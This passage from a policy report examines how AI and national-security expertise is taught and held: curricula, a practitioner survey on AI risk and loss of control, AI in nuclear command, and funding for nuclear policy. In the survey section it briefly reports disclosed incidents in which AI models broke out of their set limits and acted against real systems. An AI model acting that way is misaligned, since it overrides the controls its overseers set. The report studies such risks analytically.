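Because the grade comes before the AI's comments, students can't earn marks for its work. Smith has also moved the writing assignments into the classroom, where a student can handwrite only about 650 words in 50 minutes. Assignments therefore have to be shorter or spread over several classes, and he has to decipher the handwriting. He found that the process encouraged critical thinking but reports no measurements. His article deals mostly with AI as a tool, though he also wants students to discuss rivalry over advanced models.

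Hilbert College in New York State has gone further, with four courses for future intelligence analysts. In the first, according to the college, students use language models for analysis and forecasting and compare the models' judgments with their own. In the second, they apply AI to collecting intelligence, from intercepted signals to financial records, and study risks such as false alarms, manipulation by adversaries and too much trust in automation. In the third, on "cognitive warfare", they learn to build and detect AI systems that manipulate opinion. In the last, they attack and defend AI systems themselves. The methods include data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model will read.

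This is promotional material, so it is better evidence of what the college intends to teach than of what students learn. The sequence covers AI as a tool and in conflict unusually well for a small college. The last course also overlaps with technical safety research, because both involve looking for ways that AI systems fail. But every danger in Hilbert's description comes from a human adversary, and it doesn't mention models that pursue goals of their own. The course on manipulation also has a dual-use problem, since its graduates will know how to run the campaigns they are supposed to detect. Hilbert says it teaches where ethical limits belong, but gives no details.

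### A full course, from 2018

A much older syllabus covers the catastrophic risks that these courses leave out. Remco Zwetsloot organised a two-week research bootcamp at Yale in May 2018 and turned its readings into a course outline. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, still offers the outline to teachers and people studying alone. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Zwetsloot, 2018) starts with general readings, including a report on malicious uses of AI, another on armed forces that lose control of their own technology, and three chapters of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It then covers the plans of individual countries.

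The second part is theory, and almost none of it mentions AI. Zwetsloot asks students to stop now and then and apply it themselves. The main ideas are these:

- Bargaining: two states can both gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement, because each version favours one of them.
- Verification: a deal that nobody can check often never comes about, and even when checks are possible, their cost may put states off.
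- Communication: states struggle to make promises and threats that others believe.
- Deterrence and assurance: a state must convince its rival that it won't give way, and also that its aims are limited, or negotiations may collapse.
- The offence-defence balance: the readings include an early version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper.
- Norms and institutions: states can cooperate through informal habits or formal treaties, and each has drawbacks.

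In the third part, students apply these ideas to arms control and arms races. The standard theory of arms races assumes that spending on weapons leaves less money for other things. Zwetsloot points out that AI may be different, because investment in it can earn commercial returns and leave a country with more to spend. He also notes that when inventions spread quickly, states have less reason to invest in being first, but the race may stay closer. He draws on economists' models of "patent races", which examine whether companies try harder when they are level or when one has a clear lead.

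Other readings compare AI with earlier technologies. Zwetsloot thinks such comparisons work best when they are narrow. It may be useful to say that inspectors would have the same trouble with a particular AI application as with biotechnology, while "AI is like electricity" teaches little. Nuclear weapons are a good comparison for AI's effect on the world but a poor one for verification. Biotechnology, like AI, has few barriers to entry, though international rules on biological weapons already exist.

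Parts of the syllabus are out of date. The American strategy documents are from the Obama administration, and Zwetsloot noted that President Trump's approach was still unclear. All the readings predate today's language models. Zwetsloot wrote that there had been little research on AI arms control or AI races, which is no longer true. He also called a preventive strike against another country's AI programme a possible risk, "if probably a distant one". Less than seven years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a national strategy centred on the threat of such attacks.

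He acknowledged other gaps, including economic competition, long-term governance and non-Western views. He planned to update the document every few months, but the public copy is still marked version 1. The theory has lasted much better. Its main text on arms control, by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, dates from the early 1960s.

### Officers

Professional military education, the courses that armed forces give their officers, has less room for new subjects than a university does. In 2020 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called for officers to understand disruptive technologies more deeply. The dean of the National War College in Washington, which prepares officers for senior posts, asked one of its professors to work out what to add. The main difficulty, according to *Educating Senior Service College Students on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Ward, 2021), is that the ten-month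 course is already full, so every new lesson has to replace an old one.

Ward compared a list of new commercial technologies with a list of new military ones. AI and quantum computing were on both, and he chose AI as the topic for lessons. He wanted officers to know its vocabulary, uses and limitations, and proposed readings, a guest speaker and a seminar discussion. Some deans thought one or two such lessons would satisfy the Joint Chiefs. A practical exercise would have taught more but taken more time.

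Even this was ambitious for its time. In the 2021 academic year, only one college of the National Defense University, which includes the War College, taught AI in its core courses. Other senior military colleges mostly relied on electives and guest speakers. Ward assumed that the typical student and teacher knew little about AI.

Most of the discussion questions were about AI in war and rivalry, such as how to stop China from gaining an advantage. One was about which safety problem was most worrying, with unpredictability and bias among the suggested answers. Ward wrote that AI was "constrained to a specific task". That was a fair summary for officers in 2021, but armed forces now use general-purpose models, and a senior officer who took such a lesson may still think of AI as limited to specific tasks.

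Since then, American military training has focused more on using AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial chatbots, and offered training in using them. The US Army created a specialism in AI and machine learning for officers at about the same time. In Britain, Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear wargames between language models, leads a self-paced online course on modern warfare, surveillance and statecraft, according to King's College London's *Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Much less public information is available on whether officers anywhere have to study loss of control or AI-assisted biological weapons.

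### Diplomats

Diplomats who negotiate over weapons often lack technical training and change posts after a few years, so a short guide may be more useful to them than a degree. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation trains many of those working in Vienna. Austria's foreign ministry and a research centre at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, founded it in 2010. The Middlebury Institute is closing its degree programmes. In January 2026 the Vienna Center posted a guide to AI and weapons of mass destruction, dated September 2025.

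Bajema and Zarka's guide in *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025) starts with a primer on two kinds of AI. Predictive AI does one defined task, such as finding a pattern in sensor readings, and usually learns from carefully selected data. Generative AI, which includes chatbots, learns from huge amounts of internet text and can attempt almost any task. Bajema and Zarka advise diplomats to ask which tool, trained on which data, would help with which step, rather than what "AI" will do to weapons.

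They name three ways in which AI could help someone build a weapon. It can work on anything already turned into data, such as the genomes of pathogens. It can improve manual work that machines have taken over. It can also make better use of devices that turn digital designs into physical things, such as 3D printers and gene synthesisers.

The guide then raises three doubts about the more alarming predictions. People rarely ask why a government or terrorist group would choose AI over methods that already work. Greater capability doesn't by itself create the intention to build a weapon. And someone who obtains dangerous material must still deliver it and keep control of it. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI has so far brought an "evolution" rather than a revolution. They expect more efficiency but not much easier access for nuclear weapons, and they see new efficiencies for biological weapons,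 though the old obstacles remain.

The study relies on expert opinion because there are hardly any real cases to examine. Over a year, the researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, surveyed others and held a workshop, giving priority to people who advise governments. But such experts may share the same assumptions, and AI models have improved a good deal since the study ended. The point about intention is also weaker for terrorists than for states, because extra capability is what matters when a group already wants a biological weapon and lacks only the skill.

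The guide teaches diplomats about one kind of catastrophic risk better than most of the university material does, because it goes through the steps of making a weapon and looks at where AI would help. It doesn't cover loss of control, so diplomats would need another source for that.

### Fellowships

Fellowships and student groups fill some of the gap. AISST, a Harvard student group that works on AI safety, runs a policy fellowship in which participants read and discuss papers together. The first week of its draft syllabus includes the first 12 and a half minutes of a video on neural networks, a paper on AI and national security strategy, and an article on why progress is unlikely to slow down. The Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu begins his classes on AI safety governance with computers and coding, then moves on to deep learning in the second week. He tells students to read the texts themselves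 before asking an AI for a summary.

Both programmes teach the technology first, which the required courses at Georgetown and in King's War Studies MA don't appear to do. Their organisers can also replace a reading without asking a faculty committee. But participants choose to apply, so these programmes mostly reach people who already worry about AI. An official who has never heard of loss of control is unlikely to apply. The donors that fund much of the research also fund some larger schemes, such as RAND's training programme in technology policy.

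### What engineers don't learn

Engineers, by contrast, know how AI systems work but seldom learn what other people might do with them. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that most technical universities offer no dedicated classes on responsible research and don't make students aware of dual-use risks. Where ethics classes exist, they are often separate from the engineering courses, and students can easily regard them as irrelevant to their work.

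Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI give the example of Betaflight, free software that keeps small drones stable in the air. Ukrainian manufacturers now use it in drones that crash into their targets and explode. Islamic State adapted commercial drones and free software for attacks almost a decade ago. Engineers may also face this problem in ordinary jobs, when they have to decide whether export controls apply to their work.

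Righetti and Boulanin want teachers to discuss misuse inside the core robotics courses, at the point where students design a robot for a particular purpose. The teachers would need training first, perhaps in workshops at robotics conferences. One tool they describe would suit a classroom. Students rate how likely a misuse is and how much harm it would do, each from 1 to 3, and multiply the numbers:

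Risk score = likelihood × severity

Drone software should score higher than an open-source surgical robot, because people are more likely to misuse it and can do so on a larger scale.

The method is less suitable for catastrophes. An unlikely event with terrible consequences scores 1 × 3 = 3. Their chart labels this score as medium risk, but its caption labels it as low risk, where no action may be necessary. A three-step scale also can't distinguish an accident that kills ten people from a pandemic. A teacher who used the method for AI and biological weapons would have to add a rule that the worst outcomes need attention even when they are unlikely.

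Their claim about universities rests on two articles from 2019 and 2021, so it may be out of date. Nobody seems to have counted how many engineering degrees now cover dual-use risk. Their remedy is attractive because a lecturer can adopt it without waiting for a ministry or a professional body.

### Why teaching changes slowly

A new degree takes years to produce graduates, even when the university sets it up fairly quickly. Coastal Carolina established its cyber threat intelligence major in 2024 and admitted its first class of first-year students in autumn 2025. If those students take four years, they will graduate in 2029, and the AI models they practised on in their first year will be long out of date.

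Qualified teachers are also scarce. The few people who know both AI and security can earn more at AI companies, and governments sometimes recruit them in a hurry. Smith's department has eight full-time teachers for nearly 400 students. He thinks AI changes too fast for a teacher to be the expert in every case, so he asks students to show the class what they have found and then looks for weaknesses in it. This works for tools, which students can try themselves, but less well for catastrophic risk, because no student can safely test whether a model's advice on pathogens is correct.

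Some publishers help teachers keep their readings up to date. Just Security, an American website on law and national security, publishes *"In Focus" Syllabus Supplements*, which collect recent articles that teachers can add to existing courses. The 2025–2026 edition, last updated in August 2026, covers military AI, competition between great powers, AI companies, cyber strategy and the governance of online platforms. Its overview doesn't mention CBRN weapons or loss of control, so a teacher who relied on it would get recent readings mainly on subjects that courses already cover.

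Zwetsloot's syllabus suggests that a university could approve a permanent course on bargaining, verification and deterrence, and leave a few weeks open each year for the lecturer to cover current evidence on what AI models can do.

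## What do national security practitioners believe about AI risks?

American national security practitioners who work on AI mostly expect it to match human abilities within a decade, and nearly all of them want a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The best evidence is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published in September 2026, which measured practitioners' beliefs rather than their knowledge.

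### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and received 111 completed surveys. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked more than 70 questions, which they expected to take 30 to 50 minutes, and offered $150 for taking part. Most people answered online between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 16 answered in an interview.

The respondents know government well. Some 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of those had worked at the Defense Department. When respondents named their main areas of expertise, 55% chose technology or technology policy, 35% defence and weapons, and 28% diplomacy. Cybersecurity and intelligence had 16% each, and CBRN had 15%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because people could name several areas.)

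The survey respondents probably know more about AI than most officials. Over 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Most used AI tools at least several times a week and said they were familiar with advanced AI concepts, though the survey did not test their knowledge.

We can therefore infer little about the average official from the results. A State Department official who never thinks about AI was unlikely to be invited and had little reason to spend 40 minutes on the questions. Sample size can't correct this bias, because a thousand people from the same networks would have much the same interests. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, nevertheless describe "a sample size designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased".

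According to the appendix on limitations, the sample probably has too many people who consider AI an important policy issue, and the results may not hold outside the United States. All respondents also saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

### Threats and timelines

When asked to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second, with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third, with 39% each. Respondents thought the main weaknesses in America's defences were institutional. They most often named slow response (59%), followed by gaps in law and regulation (48%).

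Of the 42 people who answered an optional section on cybersecurity, 81% expected AI to improve every defensive capability listed, but 57% expected it to shift the balance towards attackers. These answers are compatible if attackers benefit first, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument about software would suggest.

The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for their arrival was 2032. Some 63% of respondents expected them by then, and 80% by 2035. The median guess for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038, though 20 respondents thought it would never arrive.

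Respondents also gave an early date, by which they saw a 10% chance of the event, and a late date, by which they saw a 90% chance. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as an early date after their best guess, and two more gave all three dates in reverse order. Many of these errors were probably slips on an unfamiliar form, but about one respondent in six made them, which suggests that a fair number of these practitioners rarely make such forecasts.

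### The odds of losing control

The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the two ends, so probably few respondents held a view close to the median.

Half of the respondents put the probability of this scenario occurring within ten years at 33% or higher, and a quarter put it at 75% or higher. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, misreports this result as 33% of respondents expecting the scenario within ten years.

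It is also unclear what respondents thought they were estimating. The press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the survey report usually omits that last condition. Within weeks of the survey's close, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models had broken out of their set limits and acted against real systems. These incidents count as loss of control if the question is read loosely, but a strict reading requires a loss that nobody could reverse. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

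The answers about catastrophe suggest that many people had the looser meaning in mind. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most gave lower figures, typically between 1% and 5%. Take someone who gave 33% for loss of control and 3% for catastrophe. Even if every such catastrophe began with a loss of control, the two answers would imply:

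P(catastrophe, given loss of control) ≤ 3% ÷ 33% ≈ 9%

This person must think that at least nine in ten losses of control would not cause mass death. That is reasonable if losing control means that human oversight slowly erodes, as several respondents described it in their comments.

IST's most publicised finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept in return for American leadership in AI. That is 34 of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, and less than a third of the full sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so they may not have crossed their own limit. Someone who chose "1% to 5%" twice could have meant a risk of 2% and a limit of 4%. The safer figure is the 25 people, or 45% of the 56, whose estimate was in a higher range than their limit. Of those who answered the question about acceptable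 risk, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

### Nuclear weapons and other red lines

Respondents agreed much more about what AI should not do. Some 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not control NC3 systems autonomously. Fewer supported stopping AI from starting military action that could escalate between states (70%) or banning lethal force without human authorisation (56%). The least popular red line, on AI in mass surveillance, still had 52% support.

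The near-unanimity on nuclear use is partly an endorsement of existing policy, since the United States already keeps AI out of launch decisions. Respondents disagreed more about the systems that inform those decisions. Of the 42 people who answered the optional nuclear section, mostly specialists in defence or CBRN, half were concerned about adding current or near-term AI to nuclear command, control and communications. Another 21% viewed it positively, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. The group had some trust in AI for protective functions but almost none in giving it command authority.

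The practitioners were more afraid of an accident than of a deliberate attack. When they ranked their top three risks, 62% included wrong or ambiguous recommendations from AI, and 62% included automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, in this case when time is short. Several said they might come to trust a system whose reasoning an operator can trace, but not a language model whose every statement needs checking, because nobody could check them all in the few minutes before a launch decision. Some worried that a weaker nuclear state would build an AI version of the Soviet Dead Hand system and that it would malfunction.

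The respondents saw the clearest benefit of AI in checking compliance with arms control agreements. To govern AI in nuclear systems, 72% supported confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about where AI is used, and 62% supported red lines on specific uses. Almost nobody thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

One result in the main survey looks like an error. More than a third of respondents rated the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", the top of a five-point scale, but none gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk listed. This is hard to believe with more than a hundred respondents. Perhaps the top option was missing from the other items.

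### Chemical and biological weapons

Only 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, so one person can change a result by four percentage points. The report describes them as mostly CBRN experts. But only about 17 people, 15% of the whole sample, had CBRN as their main expertise, so roughly a third of those who answered must have specialized in something else.

Just over half of respondents (52%) thought AI gave attackers the advantage, 12% thought it favoured defenders, and 24% thought the two were advancing in rough balance. IST's summary puts the share who think defence is keeping pace at only 12%, which leaves out the 24% who saw a rough balance. More respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen dual-use problems in biology (64%) than in chemistry (41%). About 70% thought AI was already making bioweapons meaningfully easier to develop or would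 do so within three years.

Most of the practitioners who commented accepted that AI can design pathogens, but they disagreed about how much this matters. Some thought that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen would still be much harder for an attacker than designing one. Others warned against assuming that today's limits will last. They also disagreed about whether small groups or states are the greater threat, since small groups may gain most from AI but states are better able to produce weapons on a large scale.

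### What practitioners think of their colleagues

When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what would help or hinder the armed forces in adopting AI, respondents wrote most often about people, and wanted a workforce that understood what AI can do and where it fails. One thought the military that learned fastest would win even with slightly worse AI. Others thought the main obstacle was data that different systems cannot share. About a quarter of the answers on obstacles blamed slow procurement.

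When asked what the national security community fails to understand about AI, many respondents described a lack of technical expertise among senior officials. In their view, an agency without its own specialists can't test a system and has to rely on the vendor's account of what the system does, which gives the vendor more influence over what the agency buys and perhaps over policy. Several respondents wanted the government to fund its own research into where AI fails.

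These complaints are evidence of an expertise gap, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. People who work on AI risks stand to gain if government believes it needs more people like them, and the survey did not measure anyone's technical knowledge. Respondents also disagreed about what their colleagues get wrong. Some thought officials overestimate AI, others thought they underestimate it, and one thought they do both in different areas. An official who cannot test a system could well do both, so the disagreement is fairly consistent with a lack of expertise.

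### Comparison with AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger study conducted a few months earlier, asked AI experts similar questions. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts, and 214 completed all three rounds.

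The experts rated 24 risks in total, but each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| | IST survey | MIT-led study |
|---|---|---|
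| Participants | 111 people in the United States | 272 people in 37 countries |
| Government experience | 87% had served in the US government | 12 people worked in government |
| Dates | April to July 2026 | September to November 2025 |
| Method | One set of answers | Three rounds, with feedback |
| Meaning of "catastrophe" | More than 10 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society |
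| Period | Until 2050 | Five years |
| Main result on catastrophe | 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance | Average probability of 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks |

Both groups put misuse first. When the AI experts picked their three main concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. That is far below IST's 72%, probably mostly because the AI experts chose from 24 fairly narrow risks, while IST's "adversarial misuse" covers several dangers. Random choices would have given each of the 24 risks 12.5%. Disinformation was also near the top in both studies, and the AI experts rated national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks.

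AI experts and practitioners differ most clearly over the concentration of power. It was the experts' second most common concern, at 23.5%, but was not among the practitioners' leading threats. IST may not have offered it as an option. People who have spent their careers watching foreign adversaries may also pay less attention to the power of American companies, though some respondents did worry about dependence on a few of them.

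The AI experts' estimates of catastrophe are not comparable with IST's figures, although they look far more pessimistic. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks within five years at 21% if nothing changes, and at 12% with practical precautions. In the MIT-led study, a risk can count as catastrophic without killing anyone if it reaches the $100 billion threshold. That threshold is low for the whole world over five years, since it works out at $20 billion a year. At least one expert reasoned this way and concluded that the cost of online scams was already well above the catastrophic level.

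The averages in the MIT-led study are also sensitive to a few very high answers, which would hardly move a median like IST's. The two groups are not entirely separate, because Tkeshelashvili also contributed to the MIT-led study, apparently as one of its experts. A fair comparison would put the same few questions, with the same definitions and dates, to both groups in the same month. It would cost little and could show whether government experience makes people more or less worried about AI.

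### What disagreement says about expertise

Estimates of 15% and 75% for the chance of losing control can't both be good estimates of the same event. The people who gave them understood the question differently, or many of them are badly wrong, or both. A career in AI and national security is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast a loss of control.

Better discussion might not reduce disagreement much. After three rounds of reading each other's arguments, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals, than about risks like cybercrime.

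Neither study selected participants for their forecasting record. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. This difference doesn't show which group is right about AI, because superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on questions whose answers became known fairly soon, and nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes decades ahead.

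Governments can act on some AI risks without knowing how likely they are. Respondents whose estimates of the probability of losing control of AI differed by a factor of five agreed almost completely that AI should not decide to launch nuclear weapons, and a rule against this is sensible at either probability. The probability matters more for choices with larger downsides, such as whether to slow AI development, and the survey is much less useful for those.

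Specialists are more useful on narrower questions with checkable answers. An engineer may know how a warning satellite produces a false alarm, and a microbiologist may know at which step an untrained person trying to grow a pathogen would fail. An agency that wants advice on AI and biological weapons would learn more by asking which step AI makes easier, and how to test that, than by asking for another estimate of the probability of disaster.

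## Where is expertise on AI and nuclear weapons lacking?

Few people seem to understand both how AI models fail and how armed forces run nuclear weapons, although nobody has counted them. The best account of the problem is the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a roundtable held in Washington on 10 February 2026. The more than 60 participants, from government, industry, universities, think tanks and foundations, concluded that policymakers often know too little about the models and that AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations.

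### Eight uses of AI

Participants complained that people argue for or against AI in nuclear systems as if it were a single thing. They listed eight uses with very different risks. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who previously worked on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff, ranked many of the same uses in a background paper. The table combines his ranking with the participants' comments.

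| Use | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulating explosions and the ageing of warheads | Lower |
| Situation monitoring | Combining satellite and radar data to detect a launch | Disputed |
| Decision-making | Advising the president during an attack | Potentially extreme |
| Planning | Choosing bomber routes and processing images of targets | Fairly low |
| Communications | Finding new routes for messages after an attack | Fairly low |
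| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predicting which part will fail | Low |
| Force management | Logistics, training and software updates | Low |
| Force direction | Assigning another missile when one fails at launch | High if the AI acts by itself |

According to CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), the risk of a particular use of AI depends on what humans still do, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

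Decision-making shows how one category can contain both mild and alarming uses. The US president already has a decision aid, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long imagines replacing it in stages:

1. The same information appears on a tablet.
2. The tablet adds three-dimensional displays and links to databases.
3. The software works out what the president seems to be looking for and offers it unasked.
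4. The software recommends courses of action, with the pros and cons of each.

Long thinks each step might be reasonable but would probably add risk. There is no obvious place to stop, so FAS suggests that officials require new tests and a new approval before anyone moves a tool from a supporting job to a more sensitive one.

Long is less worried about AI in weapon design. AI needs data on how nuclear weapons perform, and the oldest nuclear powers have most of it, so he expects them to benefit much more than a newcomer. He says China may be an exception, since it has plenty of computing power but far fewer past tests than the United States or Russia.

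### What each side doesn't know

Several participants called the gap a translation problem between communities that don't yet share a language, assumptions or incentives. For example, software developers usually consider a faster answer better, but one panellist at the roundtable argued that slowness can calm a nuclear crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy and other human contact.

Sarah Mineiro, a defence consultant, defended faster data processing in the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A president has roughly 25 to 30 minutes to respond to an intercontinental missile, and she argued that if computers process the data faster, people have more of that time to think. She and the panellist could both be right, because faster processing helps if the president gets the minutes it saves but does harm if commanders start to expect an earlier decision.

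Testing also requires both kinds of knowledge. Participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate of quality is weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular nuclear job. They wanted engineers and operators to test the human and the AI together. Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, cited the American Patriot air defence units that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while human operators were nominally in control. The operators didn't understand how the automation behaved in unfamiliar conditions, and tests of the software alone might not have revealed their lack of understanding.

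AI developers could also learn from nuclear organisations. The US armed forces continuously vet people who work with nuclear weapons, under the Personnel Reliability Program. Ankit Panda, who wrote the roundtable's other background paper, wants similar checks on people who run sensitive AI systems. He also wants the existing programme to cover AI's effects on nuclear staff, since some users have changed their behaviour after long contact with chatbots.

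All this shows what participants believe, but it doesn't measure what anyone knows. They had come to discuss the gap between the two fields, so they were likely to find one. But the practitioners in IST's survey made a similar complaint about senior officials, and a calculation shows why the gap would matter.

### How often is an alarm real?

Suppose an AI classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, looks for missile attacks in satellite data. It examines 1,000 suspicious signals a year, such as fires, rocket tests and sunlight reflecting off clouds. All the numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real system:

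- One signal in a million is a real attack, which works out at one attack in 1,000 years (p = 0.000001).
- The classifier detects 99% of real attacks (d = 0.99).
- It raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless signals (f = 0.001).

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

= 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.000999999) ≈ 0.001

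Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, although the manufacturer could truthfully claim that the classifier is 99.9% accurate. Harmless signals are so much more common than attacks that even a tiny error rate produces about one false alarm a year.

A nuclear specialist would first ask what the other sensors show. The United States uses both infrared satellites and radar. If the radar has the same error rates as the satellites and their errors are independent, alarms from both raise the chance of a real attack from 0.1% to about 50%. The specialist also knows the procedure, such as which radar station to call and who can declare an alarm false. The radar check takes time because ground radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon.

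An AI specialist would ask whether the two systems' errors are independent. Two classifiers trained on the same simulated launches may mistake the same harmless signal for a missile. If the second system repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, the chance that a double alarm is real falls from about 50% to 1%.

The AI specialist would also ask where the 0.1% came from. Developers measure an error rate on test data, and it may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. Scharre pointed out that there is no training data for nuclear war. His broader claim that AI can't adapt to new situations is too strong for today's general-purpose models, but it is a fair warning about a classifier built for one task. The 99% detection rate has the same weakness, because it can only come from tests and simulations.

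In a crisis, both specialists' corrections apply. An attack is more likely, so perhaps one signal in 1,000 comes from a real attack instead of one in a million. But armed forces on both sides also behave unusually, which might raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 5%.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One system, in quiet times | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two systems with independent errors | 1 in 2 |
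| Two systems that share 10% of their false alarms | 1 in 100 |
| One system in a crisis, with the stated error rate | 1 in 2 |
| One system in a crisis, with unfamiliar inputs | 1 in 50 |

A nuclear specialist who knew there was a crisis but trusted the stated error rate would put the chance that the alarm signalled a real attack at about 1 in 2. An AI specialist who knew that the error rate had risen, but not that there was a crisis, would put it at about 1 in 50,000. Someone who knew both would put it at 1 in 50, which is still worrying but leaves a strong case for waiting.

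Stanislav Petrov reasoned in much this way during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. In Scharre's account, Petrov wondered why the United States would start a war with only five missiles, so a real attack seemed less likely. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that new technology often malfunctions, so a false alarm seemed more likely.

A false alarm in the United States in November 1979 shows what happens when errors are not independent. Somebody had loaded a training tape into a working warning computer, which then displayed realistic data for a large attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack. Somebody had to look beyond the data on the screen to recognise the mistake.

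Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in today's partly automated system. He may be right, since AI could also correct some existing errors. But checking his claim would require the real error rates of both systems, which aren't public.

### Money for nuclear policy

Foundations pay for much of the research on nuclear policy outside government, and so for many of the jobs in which people learn the subject. *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* (Gross) puts their current support at $40 million to $50 million a year, but this often-quoted figure probably comes from older data. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives a total of about $47 million a year, apparently based on grants from 2014 to 2020. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest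 donors, which has since left the field. There seems to be no reliable total for 2026.

The MacArthur Foundation gave just over $100 million for nuclear work between 2015 and 2020, and then about $30 million in a final round. *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, published by the foundation, reports that it decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field and planned to make its last payments at the end of 2023. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, outside evaluators found in 2020 that grantees had helped to reduce nuclear risks, but the evaluators saw no clear path to the foundation's goals. These included an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030, a demanding goal because only governments could have signed one.

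The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews held between late 2022 and mid-2024. It reports that nearly half of the ten core organisations that received final grants had found at least some replacement money, though most still worried about the future. The evidence so far is less dramatic than the "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" predicted by Alexandra Toma, who had worked in peace and security philanthropy for more than 15 years. Interviewees also said that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave.

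Foundations began leaving the field long before MacArthur did. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and 25 in 1994. They partly blame the field for a shortage of new ideas and new people. Both work for PAX sapiens, which now funds nuclear projects jointly with other donors.

That joint fund began in April 2025, when the foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York and several partners promised up to $10.2 million over two years. Many people apparently want to do this work, but too few can find a funder. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that nearly 500 projects applied and 12 received a total of $5.44 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the promising proposals alone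 totaled more than $68 million, so the donors could fund about 8% of them by value.

Governments spend far more on the weapons themselves. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate of $69.2 billion for the United States alone, more than 1,000 times Toma's figure. The comparison is loose, because most of that money pays for weapons and the people who build and operate them, but it suggests that independent analysis costs relatively little.

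Very little of the new money is for AI. None of the 12 project titles in the joint fund's first round mentions AI, although one project covers emerging technologies in general and another uses AI to model escalation. Three are about nuclear weapons in space. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists a separate $400,000 grant to IST to help close the gap between nuclear policy and AI.

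### Inspectors

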